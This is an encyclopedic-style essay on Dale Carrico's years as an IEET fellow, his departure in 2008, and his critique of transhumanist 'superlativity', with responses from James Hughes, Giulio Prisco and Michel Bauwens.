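# Dale Carrico's break with the IEET and the transhumanist movement

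## Carrico's years at the IEET and how they ended

Dale Carrico is an American rhetorician. From 2004 to 2008 he was a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with close ties to the transhumanist movement. He then became one of the movement's harshest critics from the left. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome limits of body and mind such as ageing, and also the movement that promotes this view. Much of Carrico's quarrel with the movement is about whether anyone should build a movement around that view.

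In the 2000s the main transhumanist membership organisation was the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), which took the name Humanity+ in 2008. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of its founders, set up the IEET as a separate non-profit in 2004 with the bioethicist James Hughes, who became the WTA's executive director the same year. Roughly, the WTA did the activism and the IEET did the academic and policy work, but many of the same people were involved in both. Hughes resigned from the WTA post in November 2006, mainly to put more effort into the IEET, according to *Leadership changes at the WTA* (2006). The WTA's vice chair, Giulio Prisco, who also sat on the IEET's board, took over. The WTA's board then gave the job to James Clement, an attorney and entrepreneur, from 1 September 2007, and the Mormon Transhumanist Association welcomed the appointment in *James Clement Appointed Executive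 Director for the World Transhumanist Association* (2007). So when Carrico criticised organised transhumanism as an IEET fellow, he was criticising an organisation that the people who ran his own institute had also helped to lead.

Carrico was the institute's Human Rights Fellow, at first while finishing a doctorate in rhetoric at Berkeley. He also kept a blog, Amor Mundi, whose motto, "Using Technology to Deepen Democracy, Using Democracy to Ensure Technology Benefits Us All", fairly summarizes what he then meant by "technoprogressive".

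### What Carrico meant by "technoprogressive"

Carrico was already warning against the transhumanist label in *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"* (2004), the second part of which came out that December with his IEET fellowship in the byline. His early essays therefore don't fit the story of a convert losing his faith.

He complained there that the label predicts very little. If you know that someone is "transhumanist" about screening embryos or reproductive cloning, you still can't guess what they think about molecular manufacturing, space elevators, mass automation or artificial intelligence. The opposite label, "luddite", is no better, and it is unfair to the historical Luddites, who had reason to fear how the new machines would change their lives. Contrasting the two labels suggests two coherent camps, when most people's attitudes shift from one technology to the next. Carrico added that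 most people would hear either word as an insult.

He proposed two looser terms in their place and called the definitions provisional. A bioconservative is hesitant about technological development and strongly opposes modifying human beings, in the name of what is natural. The motive may be religious conservatism or left-wing environmentalism. A "tech-progressive" actively supports technological development, and supports people who choose to modify their own bodies and minds. Tech-progressives also believe that technology can be "profoundly empowering and emancipatory" when accountable democratic authorities regulate it, so that everyone with a stake gets a fair share of the costs, risks and benefits.

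Carrico called the bioconservative and tech-progressive positions "sensibilities" and denied that they sort people into "two perfectly separate tribes". He said that many people would take the bioconservative side on some issues and the tech-progressive side on others, and that the more reasonable people on both sides would oppose technology that is unsafe, unfair or undemocratic.

On substance, though, Carrico was a good deal closer to the transhumanists in 2004 than his later reputation suggests. He defended "morphological freedom", the practice of consensual genetic, prosthetic and cognitive self-modification, and had little patience with appeals to human nature. He wrote calmly about "superlative technologies" such as rejuvenation medicine, which he imagined as offering more ways to be human, none of them more human than any other. A few years later he used "superlative" to describe what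 he thought was wrong with the whole movement. But a transhumanist would notice that, in the same passage, Carrico neither feared nor hoped for technologies that would make some people "more than human".

The definition had changed a little by June 2005. In 2004 Carrico had put support for technology first and the democratic condition second. *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia* (2005) puts the condition first. It holds that technical change can and should be emancipatory "so long as" legitimate democratic processes regulate it, and that technoprogressives support "such" development. A related essay, "Technoprogressivism Beyond Technophilia and Technophobia", adds that technical progress and social progress are each inadequate without the other. New knowledge and more powerful tools are not progress until their costs and benefits are justly distributed. Carrico, now known for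 mocking technophiles, also argued there that better democracy, less violence and wider rights, however desirable, are not enough to deal with the problems of a technological society unless science and technology advance to support them.

By February 2007 Carrico had decided that social and political progress had a "structural priority" over technical progress. In an essay on the IEET site, he gave two main reasons. First, science depends on stable, informed and accountable societies. Second, he argued, corporate and military competition currently drives most technical development, so policy advice presented as neutral ends up endorsing those conditions by taking them for granted.

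He also allowed technical questions a "strategic priority", without contradicting himself. Plenty of organisations already work for social progress in general (he mentioned Oxfam and the American Civil Liberties Union). Technoprogressives are most useful when they know something others don't, usually the promise or danger of a particular technology. The risk is that a group that campaigns on technical questions because its members quarrel less about them will lose sight of the politics and undermine it. This reads like advice to the institute that published it, though Carrico addressed technoprogressives at large.

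The essay closes by warning against confusing practical politics with the "subcultural politics of self-celebration and membership-outreach". Carrico called his complaints on that subject "very regular jeremiads", so his readers knew them well by early 2007. His tone was still friendly. He wrote that he had nothing against the pleasures of belonging and relied on such memberships himself, but wanted people to stop mistaking them for politics. One of his central objections to a transhumanist movement was therefore on the institute's own website thirteen months before he left.

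### Working with Hughes

None of this kept Carrico from working with Hughes, and the two agreed closely on some policies, including a basic income, an unconditional payment to everyone that is large enough to live on. The USBIG Network, an American network for discussing the idea, held its Fourth Congress in New York on 4–6 March 2005. According to its *USBIG Newsletter* (2005), 100 to 150 people attended some 70 presentations. Carrico spoke there on a panel with Hughes. He defended a version of what he sometimes called "pay-to-peer", arguing that a basic income would support citizens' own creative and critical work and counter the concentration of wealth caused by automation and outsourcing.

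The detail about the panel is Carrico's own recollection, from his 2009 post *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* ("Robot Cult" is his term of abuse for organised transhumanism). The post attacks Hughes, so Carrico had no obvious reason to exaggerate how close they had been.

Some of Carrico's writing from the time is friendlier, and in 2005, at least, he and Hughes were on the same side of the argument over "technoprogressive social democracy". *A Quick Word on BIG and p2p and Such* (August 2005) followed up a post that had set out a programme under that name. In it, Carrico traced basic income back to Thomas Paine, who had proposed paying everyone fifteen pounds at the age of twenty-one and ten pounds a year from fifty. He credited Hughes with pointing him to a relevant book, Douglas Rushkoff's *Open Source Democracy*. He also observed that many of the readers who had bristled most at his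 programme were the free-marketeers who crowded American technology forums.

The larger joint project was a conference at Stanford on "Human Enhancement Technologies and Human Rights", which the IEET (2005) announced that November for the following May. Critics feared that enhancement would deepen discrimination against women, people of colour, the poor and disabled people, and some bioethicists wanted a global treaty banning it as a crime against humanity. Defenders answered that enhancement was inseparable from bodily autonomy and reproductive freedom. Hughes (2006) advertised the event on a transhumanist mailing list in *IEET Enhancement Conf*, listing Bostrom among the speakers, and two Stanford centres and the Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics among the co-sponsors.

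Biographical notes on Carrico list him as the conference chair, while George Dvorsky, in a report on the IEET site, called Hughes the organiser. Both could be true, but how the two men divided the work is unclear. Dvorsky also thought the mix of sponsors had kept the event free of the "technorapturesque mood" of similar gatherings, which must have suited Carrico.

Carrico's own talk, which he summarised beforehand in *Alone With Our Thoughts* (2006), was about a difficulty in his position. Morphological freedom rests on consent, meaning that you may alter yourself if you really agree to it. But consenting is something a mind does, so it is harder to establish that a person has consented when the mind is what will be altered. Carrico thought this might reveal problems in the defence of morphological freedom generally.

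The conference also shows how the use of Carrico's word "technoprogressive" was changing. Reason's *Human Rights and Human Enhancement*, a press report from Stanford, lists the IEET among "a number of technoprogressive groups" behind the event. Carrico had offered the word as a name for a sensibility, but the report applied it to organisations. Hughes, in a passage that Carrico quoted in 2009, used it for "the left-of-center varieties of techno-optimism and transhumanism", which makes it partly a name for a wing of the movement. As late as 2016, in a letter on the IEET site, Hughes described part of the institute's work as winning a legitimate place in bioethics for the "technoprogressive approach" to enhancement.

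Carrico eventually stopped using the word. In a comment under the 2009 post, he explained that he did so when he realised that transhumanists were using it in their public relations "to mainstream their message". He partly blamed himself, and now thought that any term that invites people to identify with it was always open to being co-opted in this way. He didn't say when he changed his mind, so it is unclear whether this was before or after he left the institute.

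### The notice of March 2008

The institute kept publishing Carrico after he turned against its allies. In November 2007 it was still republishing his posts from Amor Mundi, including attacks on transhumanist ideas. That autumn it also ran a reply by Prisco, "In Defense of Superlativity." Superlativity was Carrico's name for talk of technology that promises superintelligence, superlongevity or superabundance.

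Carrico's association with the IEET ended four months later. On 18 March 2008, the institute announced in *Thanks to Carrico and Corwin* (2008) that Carrico and an intern, Anne Corwin, "won't be part of the IEET this year". It said it was sad to report this and that both had given "great service". Prisco, who had just been arguing with Carrico in public, wrote a tribute on behalf of the board. Prisco said that Carrico's arguments had "made a deep impact on many persons associated with the IEET" and had persuaded them to adopt "a more mature political outlook". Prisco also recommended Amor Mundi as one of the best sources of political and cultural insight and promised to keep following it.

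Something like a reason is given for Corwin's departure, which is that she was moving on to activism for longer lives with the Methuselah Foundation and to work on neurodiversity and disability. No reason is given for Carrico's, only that he would continue to blog. The phrase "this year" suggests an appointment that wasn't renewed, but it doesn't show whether Carrico resigned, the institute let him go, or the fellowship simply ran out.

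His own posts from the period don't settle it either. On 27 April 2008, less than six weeks after the notice, Carrico published *Greg Egan on the Transhumanists* (2008), about scathing remarks by the science fiction writer Greg Egan, who had written that he treated the self-description "Transhumanist" as "a useful filter to identify crackpots". The philosopher Russell Blackford, on whose blog Egan was commenting, hoped that the movement could mend its image by becoming more inclusive. Carrico replied that the trouble went deeper than image. He argued that a movement based on a shared identity excludes people by its nature, yet this one wanted sweeping changes that would affect everyone. The post shows what Carrico thought of transhumanist organisations in the spring of 2008, but it doesn't mention the fellowship. His 2009 post looks back on working with Hughes but gives no account of leaving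 the institute.

A disagreement over ideas probably contributed to Carrico's departure, but nobody involved wrote that it was the cause. The timing fits a break over his quarrel with Prisco, and by then Carrico plainly regarded organised transhumanism as a mistake. But the institute had tolerated his attacks for at least a year, and Prisco's tribute does not read like the end of a feud, though farewell notices are usually polite. The joint announcement of his and Corwin's departures does not suggest a purge either, since Corwin was leaving for a cause that many transhumanists share.

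Justice De Thézier, a contemporary of Carrico's and the founder of the Quebec Transhumanist Association, was far more explicit. On Cyborg Democracy, a group blog to which Carrico had also contributed, he announced a New Year's resolution to "quit transhumanism". The conservative religious magazine First Things quoted the announcement with approval in *A Transumanist Loses That New Time Religion*. The year is uncertain, but De Thézier still wrote of the "WTA", a name the organisation gave up in 2008, so he most likely made the resolution in January 2008 or earlier, before Carrico's fellowship ended.

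De Thézier gave three reasons: transhumanists supported technology, especially fringe science, uncritically; they had an "us vs. them" tribal mentality; and they fell too easily for utopian and dystopian hype about the future. He had spent a year as a self-appointed devil's advocate inside the WTA, and had concluded that these faults were built into transhumanism and that no one person could change them. The second reason is very close to what Carrico had been writing since 2004. But De Thézier had founded a transhumanist association and was renouncing his own beliefs, whereas Carrico had warned against the label since his first year as a fellow, and in March 2008 he gave up, or lost, a post at a think tank.

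## Carrico's reasons for rejecting the transhumanist movement

By the autumn of 2007, a few months before his fellowship ended, Carrico had turned years of scattered complaints into a single argument, which he called the critique of superlativity. He gave a short version in a reply to Prisco that the IEET published on 28 November 2007. It makes five charges against superlative talk about technology:

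1. It is so exaggerated that it distorts public debate about science and technology, at a time when the public urgently needs to have that debate.
2. It inflames the irrational fears and fantasies about power that technology tends to stir up anyway.
3. It encourages groups built on faith and shared identity, which are psychologically harmful and bad for democracy.
4. It encourages elitist, alarmist and escapist attitudes that suit people who already hold power, whatever the politics of those who spread it.
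5. It shows, in an extreme form, how irrational and authoritarian mainstream talk of "progress" and "global development" has become.

Carrico thought the movement was marginal and many of its beliefs silly, but he spent years on it mainly because he thought transhumanists said openly what advertisers and development experts would be embarrassed to say, that technology will do away with ignorance, death and scarcity. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013), an article for the journal Existenz, he went further and called futurology the prevailing language of "neoliberal public life", from World Bank reports to TED talks. He gave another reason, quoted in *The necessary critique of transhumanism* by the P2P Foundation, which promotes peer-to-peer cooperation and often republished him on its blog. Most of the reactionary movements of modern times, he said, began as marginal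 subcultures of young men who were sure they held the keys to history. This argument is weak on its own, since most marginal subcultures stay marginal.

Carrico made the charge about democracy most fully in *The Anti-Democratizing Politics of Superlativity* (2008), which he posted on 4 April, about two weeks after the institute announced that he was leaving. He defined democratic politics there as the way people who want different things settle disputes without violence, with more and more of those affected having a say. A group with a shared identity, he argued, wants its own vision to win and needs outsiders to define itself against. Small, odd groups also become defensive. Some play down their strangest beliefs in public to attract members, and others unite around their leaders. Carrico thought both habits were undemocratic even in people who sincerely believed in democracy.

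He then listed more concrete dangers. In his view, talk of "existential risk" (threats to humanity's survival) and of ever faster change gives people excuses to bypass democratic decisions. Attention to security and robotics helps justify military research. Contempt for majority opinion leads to calls for rule by experts, and words like "innovation" and "competitiveness" make a free-market programme sound like neutral description.

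A commenter asked Carrico to name specific people, and pointed out that any warning, including one about global warming, can serve as an excuse to bypass democracy. Carrico found such requests frustrating but granted that they had "a certain undeniable force". He said he was relying on more than fifteen years of watching transhumanists, and that they would dismiss any single example as unrepresentative. He suggested that critics build a wiki to collect the evidence, but his post contains almost none. He calls climate change and weapons proliferation real risks there, but doesn't explain how to tell a warning that undermines democracy from one that informs it.

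### The comparison with God

Carrico's best-known claim is that superlative technology is theology in disguise. *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, which the institute published in October 2007, matches each of the movement's three main promises with a traditional attribute of God and with some ordinary human work.

| Attribute of God | Superlative promise | Ordinary counterpart |
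|---|---|---|
| Omniscience (knowing everything) | Superintelligence | Well-supported knowledge |
| Omnipotence (being able to do anything) | Superlongevity | Healthcare that people consent to |
| Omnibenevolence (being perfectly good) | Superabundance | Wealth held in common |

Theologians have long struggled to reconcile omnipotence, omniscience and perfect goodness. If God can do anything, it is hard to see how God could already know everything that will happen, and if God is also perfectly good, it is hard to explain why there is so much suffering. Carrico thinks a godlike humanity would inherit the same puzzles. He accepts that no technology could make anyone literally omniscient, but suggests that "superintelligence" makes this impossible ideal feel possible, much as picturing an old man with a long beard makes God imaginable to a child. In his view, the religious ideal is the source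 of people's passion, but the promise makes sense only insofar as it draws on the ordinary work in the last column.

He also distinguished superlative technology from religion, because believers contemplate a being beyond human limits, whereas the technology is supposed to let people escape those limits themselves. Carrico, an atheist, didn't object to private faith, but he did object when people presented a faith as science or tried to use it to settle political questions that belong to everybody.

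The comparison explains why people gather around these ideas better than it shows that the ideas are false. A machine could be far more intelligent than any human without knowing everything, so the puzzles about omniscience wouldn't apply to it. Carrico also argued separately from the track record of AI predictions, writing in 2013 that the champions of artificial intelligence had always failed in theirs, a remark that has dated badly.

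In the 2013 article, Carrico also changes the scheme by pairing omnipotence with "supercapacitation", a general increase in what people can do that includes superlongevity. Supercapacitation fits omnipotence better than superlongevity alone does, since someone could live for ten thousand years without being able to do very much.

### Why no politics of technology is neutral

The argument that bears most directly on the IEET starts from the seemingly absurd claim that there is no such thing as technology.

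Clothes, ploughed fields and languages are all human techniques, but few people think of them as technology, a word they tend to use for whatever is new. Carrico quotes a joke by the futurist Jamais Cascio that technology is "anything invented since you turned 13". So what counts as technology depends on habit and culture. Carrico thinks this is also political, because people stop asking whether familiar arrangements could have been different.

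"Technology" is only a general word for many particular devices and methods, which people fund, test, regulate, sell, repair and throw away. Nobody has a reason to be for or against all of them. Someone who likes vaccines and hates landmines has judged each by what it does to people, which requires moral and political values. In extracts collected in P2P Foundation's *The political critique of superlativism*, Carrico concludes that political commitments come before technical assessments and that no amount of technical calculation can replace them.

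Politics also affects what a device does once people have it. In a series of tweets, Carrico (2016) gave the example of automation, which futurists in the 1950s promised would bring everyone prosperity and leisure. It mostly didn't, and he blamed successful right-wing politics against organised labour, which let the gains go to the rich. How much of today's inequality comes from weak unions is debatable, but his point requires only that the machines alone didn't determine who would benefit.

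Carrico objected to organising a movement to support technology as such. He argued that progress is always progress towards something, and that left and right want different things. If a movement doesn't say who should own new machines, who should pay for them and who should benefit, the people who already have money and power will decide. A movement that calls itself neutral between left and right will therefore leave existing power in place in practice, and its left-wing members will help it do so, whatever they intend. Carrico later criticised Hughes by name on this point.

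Some people did hold the view Carrico was attacking. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, a recent scholarly article critical of this tradition, describes an "up wing" of techno-utopian and early transhumanist thought that has long treated technology as a way out of political and ethical disputes. In *Technopolitics is Not Beyond Left and Right After All*, Hughes recalls that many technology debates in the 2000s had left-wingers and right-wingers on both sides. That is compatible with Carrico's argument, because an issue can divide both the left and the right without being neutral between them.

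But the argument also seems to rule out legitimate coalitions. Catholics and secular liberals campaign together against the death penalty while disagreeing about abortion, and this does not mean the liberals are working for the Church. If that coalition is legitimate, it is unclear why socialists and libertarians cannot be transhumanists together.

Carrico's best answer is that a campaign against the death penalty has one definite aim, so everyone can see what it would change and tell when it has succeeded. "More technology" isn't a definite aim, and once someone specifies it, the members' other disagreements return because they want different technologies on different terms. The campaign's supporters also don't have to adopt an identity. The argument is therefore strong against a general movement for technology but weak against socialists and libertarians who lobby together for research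 into ageing, provided that the socialists keep fighting about who will get the treatments. The P2P Foundation took roughly this position. In its introduction, it endorsed Carrico's criticisms as "very valid and important", but said that it looked for common ground with groups without having to like their other aims, and would work with democratically minded transhumanists.

Carrico shows that a movement for technology must have some politics, but he doesn't show that those politics must be conservative. Members on the left might win the argument within the movement. If Prisco's farewell tribute was sincere, Carrico's own years at the IEET had done some good.

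### What is left without the superlatives

Carrico often ended his attacks by saying that nobody needs to join a "Robot Cult" to support better medicine. Without its superlative promises, transhumanism is left with wider access to healthcare, people's right to make decisions about their own bodies, and public support for science. Millions of people already want these things, and much larger organisations campaign for them. The promises make transhumanism distinctive, but Carrico says they also make it a faith. Cannon (2009), in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, agreed with him about superlativity but denied that transhumanism depends on it.

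The dilemma is strongest against people who switch between the two positions, defending "better healthcare" to outsiders and promising immortality to each other. It is weaker against someone in between, such as a biologist who thinks medicine could slow ageing a good deal, isn't certain of it, and believes governments spend too little on finding out. Her position is more ambitious than wider access to existing treatments, but it requires no faith. Carrico could still ask what she gains by calling herself a transhumanist, and it isn't obvious that she gains anything. But that objection would apply only to the label and the organisation, not to her hopes for medicine.

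In the P2P Foundation extracts, Carrico argued against trying to prepare for distant technologies. If radical longevity medicine ever arrived, he said, people would have shaped it through many small struggles over the science and politics of their own day. He thought that arguing years in advance about which future is likely wouldn't clarify any of those struggles, and that it takes attention from subjects like malware and gene therapy, which are already hard enough to explain to the public.

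Carrico is right that speculation can crowd out present problems, but he overstates the case when he says "not one" of those struggles. In his own 2006 talk at Stanford, he asked how anyone could consent to having their mind altered, and a society would do well to think about that question before the treatments are common.

### Transhumanists and bioconservatives as mirror images

In 2004 Carrico had sided with the tech-progressives against the bioconservatives. In the 2013 article he grouped bioconservatives with transhumanists and rejected both. He coined a matching word, "supernative", for the bioconservative outlook.

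Carrico argues that transhumanists identify with an improved human who doesn't exist yet, while bioconservatives identify with a natural human who never existed, since human ways of life have always depended on tools and have always changed. In his view, both therefore care more about an imagined human than about the varied people who are alive. He also argues that both let someone other than the patient decide which bodies are acceptable, transhumanists by deciding what counts as an enhancement and bioconservatives by trying to ban safe treatments that people want.

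Carrico calls both outlooks eugenic. He uses the word for any attempt by an elite to decide what kinds of people there should be, regardless of what those people want, and not only for the selective breeding and forced sterilisation it usually brings to mind. This is why he distrusts the word "enhancement". Training that improves exam results may make a student lose the habit of thinking critically. Whether it improves the student depends on what you value, and people who just say "enhancement" don't address that question.

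Carrico argues that both sides also believe the hype. His example is C. S. Lewis, whose *The Abolition of Man* warned that "man's power over nature" is really a power that some people have over others. Carrico agrees, but he thinks Lewis also assumed that scientists were on their way to remaking human nature, and fell back on dogma to resist them. Carrico prefers the political theorist Hannah Arendt, whose motto is the title of his blog. She held that science can't determine whether a scientific achievement is worth having, and that citizens, including scientists, have to decide that together in ordinary language.

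"Eugenic" fits some transhumanists much better than others. Carrico points out that some openly want to rehabilitate the word. It doesn't fit someone who defends morphological freedom, as Carrico had done and as a transhumanist also can.

Carrico's alternative starts from consent, and he applied it to deafness in *Extremism in the Defense of Diversity Is No Vice* (2007). In his view, a deaf person may accept or refuse treatment, whether or not the choice makes them more conventional, and is a full citizen either way. But the consent has to be informed and free from pressure, which for Carrico requires social support, including a basic income, healthcare and education.

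The harder case is parents who use screening to have a deaf child. Some critics call this violence against the child. Carrico disagrees because deaf people can give or refuse consent. He would forbid choices that left a person unable to do so. He also distrusts the idea that parents must aim for the "optimal" child, since a generation earlier the same reasoning would have justified subjecting gay people to coercive therapy or preventing their birth.

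The child hasn't consented, so for Carrico the case depends on whether the child will be able to consent later. This is a low standard, and many serious disadvantages wouldn't prevent a child from meeting it. He admitted that consent was only a rule of thumb and would usually leave the details of policy open.

### The later versions

The 2013 article is calmer than the blog. It doesn't use the term "Robot Cult", and in it Carrico says that his distinctions are not particularly original. He had long contrasted "The Future", which is one group's current wishes presented as a destination, with "futurity", the openness that comes from sharing the world with people who want different things. The article gives this contrast a firmer basis by tying futurity to Arendt's idea of natality, that every action, like every birth, begins something whose consequences nobody can know in advance.

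In the article, Carrico also asks whether readers should treat papers by transhumanists such as Bostrom and the philosopher Max More partly as promotion for their organisations. More had recently edited *The Transhumanist Reader* and ran Alcor, an organisation that freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them. Carrico grants that arguments are best judged on their merits, and that what a critic considers close reading may feel like hate speech to a member of the subculture. A writer's affiliations can be a reason to suspect bias without showing that an argument is wrong.

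In October 2007 Carrico was still offering his own "Technoprogressive formulations" as the democratic alternative to superlativity, but by 2015 he had turned against the technoprogressives as well. He now considered them unreliable progressives, too quick to ally themselves with reactionaries and to excuse present inequality by pointing to future progress. He thought these faults came from the way technoprogressives thought about technology, not just from the particular people he had met.

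## How James Hughes and other transhumanists answered

Carrico's criticism of technoprogressives applied above all to James Hughes, who was still running the IEET after Carrico left. Hughes set out his case in early 2009, after Michel Bauwens, the founder of the P2P Foundation, asked him for recent progressive interpretations of transhumanism. His reply, *A progressive interpretation of transhumanist politics*, gave a short history of the movement.

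He probably wrote the essay for Re-public, a Greek online journal about democratic politics, since he refers in it to an interview "in this issue". Marc Roux, who guided the journal's special issue on transhumanism, interviewed Hughes that year. The issue included more than one side of the debate. According to the blog post *Greek online journal Re-public special issue on transhumanism*, Carrico wrote for it, and so did De Thézier, who had quit the movement.

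Hughes traces transhumanism to the Enlightenment. People have always wanted to escape illness and death, he says, but this desire became transhumanism only when they turned from magic to science. In the eighteenth century, the French philosophers Diderot and Condorcet were already suggesting that people might one day live far longer, build intelligent machines and free themselves from drudgery. French Enlightenment thinkers tended to want equality and a strong democratic state, while the British and Americans put more trust in markets. Hughes argues that transhumanists inherited this political disagreement and still have it.

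Hughes used this history to explain why the movement once looked so right-wing. Some of its early twentieth-century founders, such as the scientists J. D. Bernal and J. B. S. Haldane, were Marxists. But eugenics, which both left and right had supported, made the post-war left wary of plans to improve human beings, and environmentalism and the New Left made it warier of technology in general. Free-marketeers took the left's place, and in the 1990s Max More's Extropy Institute became the first organised transhumanist group. Europeans then set up the WTA, partly in reaction to the Institute's politics. Hughes therefore saw left-wing transhumanists as recovering an old tradition, and he cited polls in which they outnumbered the economic right.

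In the interview with Roux, which the IEET also published, Hughes said technoprogressives wanted governments to pay for research into treatments such as anti-ageing therapies, test them through agencies independent of business, and give everyone access to those that proved safe. They also wanted governments to regulate the most dangerous technologies internationally. Governments would eventually need to provide a basic income, he said, because robots and artificial intelligence would leave more and more people unable to find work. Technoprogressives would also define citizens as "competent persons" rather than "adult humans", so that enhanced animals and sentient machines could qualify.

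Hughes also denied that technology would bring any of this about by itself. He told Roux that technology changes "the terrain on which we struggle" without making victory more or less certain. Carrico often accused transhumanists of technological determinism, the belief that technology determines how society develops, but he and Hughes agreed on this point.

Hughes called singularitarians a "millennialist" subculture, ranging from naive optimists to fatalists who expected catastrophe. In an article for Zygon, a journal of religion and science, he again listed them separately from technoprogressives. He thought that many transhumanists outside this subculture had begun to work seriously on regulation and security, and that this had weakened the movement's anti-government right.

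### Carrico's answer to Hughes

Carrico replied in February 2009. He shared Hughes's support for a basic income and his dislike of singularitarian prophecy, but thought Hughes was wrong to treat support for a basic income as part of transhumanism and belief in the Singularity as marginal to it. Only a "vanishingly small minority" of transhumanists wanted a basic income, he wrote, and more of them would probably attack it as "evil socialism". An "overwhelming majority" believed in some version of the Singularity and thought it urgently important.

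The first half of this is a little unfair, because Hughes had credited support for a basic income to "many of us technoprogressives", not to transhumanists in general. But if he was speaking only for the movement's left wing, he had not defended the movement as a whole, which was roughly Carrico's complaint.

The second half depends on what counts as believing in the Singularity. Carrico counted anyone who accepted "some version" of it, from a vague sense that change is speeding up to specific claims about machines outperforming people. Hughes meant a group with quasi-religious hopes and fears. Someone can expect machines to become more intelligent than people without joining that group, and Hughes's own case for a basic income relies on machines becoming able to replace a great many workers. So most transhumanists could have believed in the Singularity in Carrico's sense while only a minority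 were singularitarians in Hughes's. One singularitarian commenting on Carrico's post guessed that fewer than half of transhumanists were really concerned about the Singularity, and protested that Hughes had insulted his subculture.

Carrico also applied his argument against neutral technology politics to the movement's members. They included socialists, greens and anarcho-capitalists, and he found it hard to say what politics they shared. Anarcho-capitalists, for example, want to abolish the state and leave its work to the market, so they would reject almost all of Hughes's programme.

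Hughes said that these disagreements had caused "many skirmishes". He claimed only that transhumanists agreed on most cultural questions and on what he called the "relatively modest claim" that it would be good if people were allowed to use technology to transcend the limits of body and brain. That is enough agreement for a coalition, but much less than a shared politics of technology. People can also defend this freedom without being transhumanists, as Hughes practically admitted when he praised bioethicists who defended enhancement but rejected the label.

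Carrico wrote that Hughes supported "many genuinely progressive" policies, which he found "delightful", and called him a "well-meaning decent person of the democratic left". But he thought that Hughes, whatever his intentions, was helping authoritarian causes whose success would horrify him. Carrico named no cause that had gained from Hughes's involvement.

One reason for a left-winger to stay in the transhumanist movement is that leaving would abandon it to the libertarians. In *Technoprogressivism Under Trump*, Hughes (2016) said that the IEET had emerged partly to balance the influence of libertarian Silicon Valley billionaires. He also saw the institute as a go-between that told futurists about laws and policy debates they didn't know about, and told policymakers about technologies they dismissed as science fiction. A general campaign for healthcare wouldn't fill that role. In the same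 interview, however, Hughes suggested that technoprogressives might have to set aside their fight with libertarians to resist the far right. Carrico had long worried about such alliances, although this one at least had a definite aim, and Hughes meant to resume the fight afterwards.

Bauwens, who liked both men's politics, took a position between theirs. In *trashing transhumanism*, Bauwens (2009) told a mailing list that the WTA had become "mostly center-left" and that extreme libertarians no longer dominated the movement as they had ten years before. But in a later exchange with Carrico, in *Transhumanism and Adorno*, Bauwens (2010) agreed that transhumanism had no potential "as a movement". He said he would keep working with individual transhumanists because some of them were active in free software and open manufacturing.

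### Who inherits the Enlightenment

Carrico thought Hughes had turned the Enlightenment, a long and bad-tempered argument, into a programme. In his view, a few remarks by Condorcet and Diderot about longer lives and intelligent machines didn't make them early transhumanists, and those remarks left out most of what the Enlightenment was about. He also resented the suggestion that people who resist transhumanism are resisting the Enlightenment. He considered his own attack on the movement a defence of critical thinking against a new kind of faith.

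Hughes did leave room for argument, since his whole account rests on a quarrel between two wings of the movement. In the IEET's 2010 essay series *Problems of Transhumanism*, he traced the movement's internal conflicts to conflicts among Enlightenment thinkers. A writer for The New Atlantis, an American journal critical of transhumanism, would not have relied on his intellectual history but thought the issues were serious.

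The history matters less than Hughes and Carrico supposed, because a movement's descent from Enlightenment thinkers like Condorcet doesn't determine whether it is good for democracy. Carrico is also a counterexample to the idea that opposition to transhumanism comes from opposition to reason or science.

Hughes made a more useful concession in the same series. In *Problems of Transhumanism*, he wrote that transhumanists were overwhelmingly civil libertarians and mostly preferred democracy to the alternatives. But he added that many doubted whether ordinary people could judge their own interests, and that some openly preferred to win over powerful elites rather than the public. Carrico had been saying this for years, usually without examples, and Hughes, the movement's leading social democrat, now agreed with part of it.

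The two also disagreed about disability. Carrico feared that Hughes was too confident about which bodies and minds were best, and too willing to impose his view as healthcare. Hughes had told Roux that "the elimination of cognitive and physical disabilities" would let more people take part in society. He didn't say anyone should be forced to accept treatment, but he treated disability as the obstacle. Carrico wanted disabled people to be full citizens whether or not they chose to change.

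### The exchange with Prisco

Giulio Prisco answered Carrico earlier and more bluntly than Hughes did. In an October 2007 argument that Carrico posted as *Superlative Church* (2007), Prisco said that his beliefs about the far future had no effect on his politics. He saw no reason why believing in a superintelligent machine should change his opinion of healthcare, network security or civil rights, because such a machine had nothing to do with them.

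Carrico thought that such beliefs were bound to affect people's judgement. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, that programmers who look forward to machines with real judgement build word processors that "correct" sentences that have nothing wrong with them. He also mentioned disputes over whether "nanotechnology" should mean current work on tiny materials or the far more ambitious machines that futurists imagine, which could affect who gets public money. Prisco was confident that real AI would arrive relatively soon, a forecast that looks better now than it did then, but he replied that he hated automatic correction and always turned it off.

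Prisco's claim is too strong, because beliefs about the future do affect present politics, as they did when Hughes argued for a basic income. But that example is also awkward for Carrico, because Hughes used a belief about distant machines to support a policy Carrico wanted.

Prisco also accused Carrico of having the same attitude towards transhumanists as political movements that had shut out gay people because of their private lives. He admitted that the comparison was "wildly inappropriate" in terms of suffering, since Carrico had no power to harm him. The comparison is also weak because someone's beliefs about technology might indicate their views on technology policy, whereas their sexuality doesn't. Carrico thought the comparison showed how people who build an identity around a prediction begin to hear disagreement as persecution.

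In November the argument moved to the IEET's site and became more philosophical. In his essay "In Defense of Superlativity", Prisco assumed that nothing is supernatural and argued that bodies and minds must therefore be machines, which people could in principle learn to understand, copy and improve. He thought he was the information in his brain because he didn't see what else he might be. If that is right, people could someday "upload" a mind, transferring it to a computer that would outlast the brain. Prisco expected this around the end of the century or in the next one. He would probably be dead by then, so he had signed up to have his body frozen because he thought any chance of revival was better than none.

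In his reply, as the IEET published it, Carrico first complained that Prisco hadn't addressed any of the five charges against superlativity. He then argued that a machine is something somebody devised, and that many natural things, such as organisms, are not machines in that sense. Calling the body a machine, he said, makes it sound as though someone could simply design a better one. Information, too, always exists in some material, so Carrico doubted that it made sense to speak of a self "migrating" out of its body. He also asked whether the information Prisco meant was his memories, his dispositions, or whatever would make a copy seem the same to other people.

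The objection about machines doesn't weaken Prisco's argument much, because he can stop using the word "machine". He needs only the claim that brains work by physical processes that people could understand and reproduce. He also doesn't need to claim that information can exist without matter. A song has to be stored on something, but you can still copy it from a record to a hard drive.

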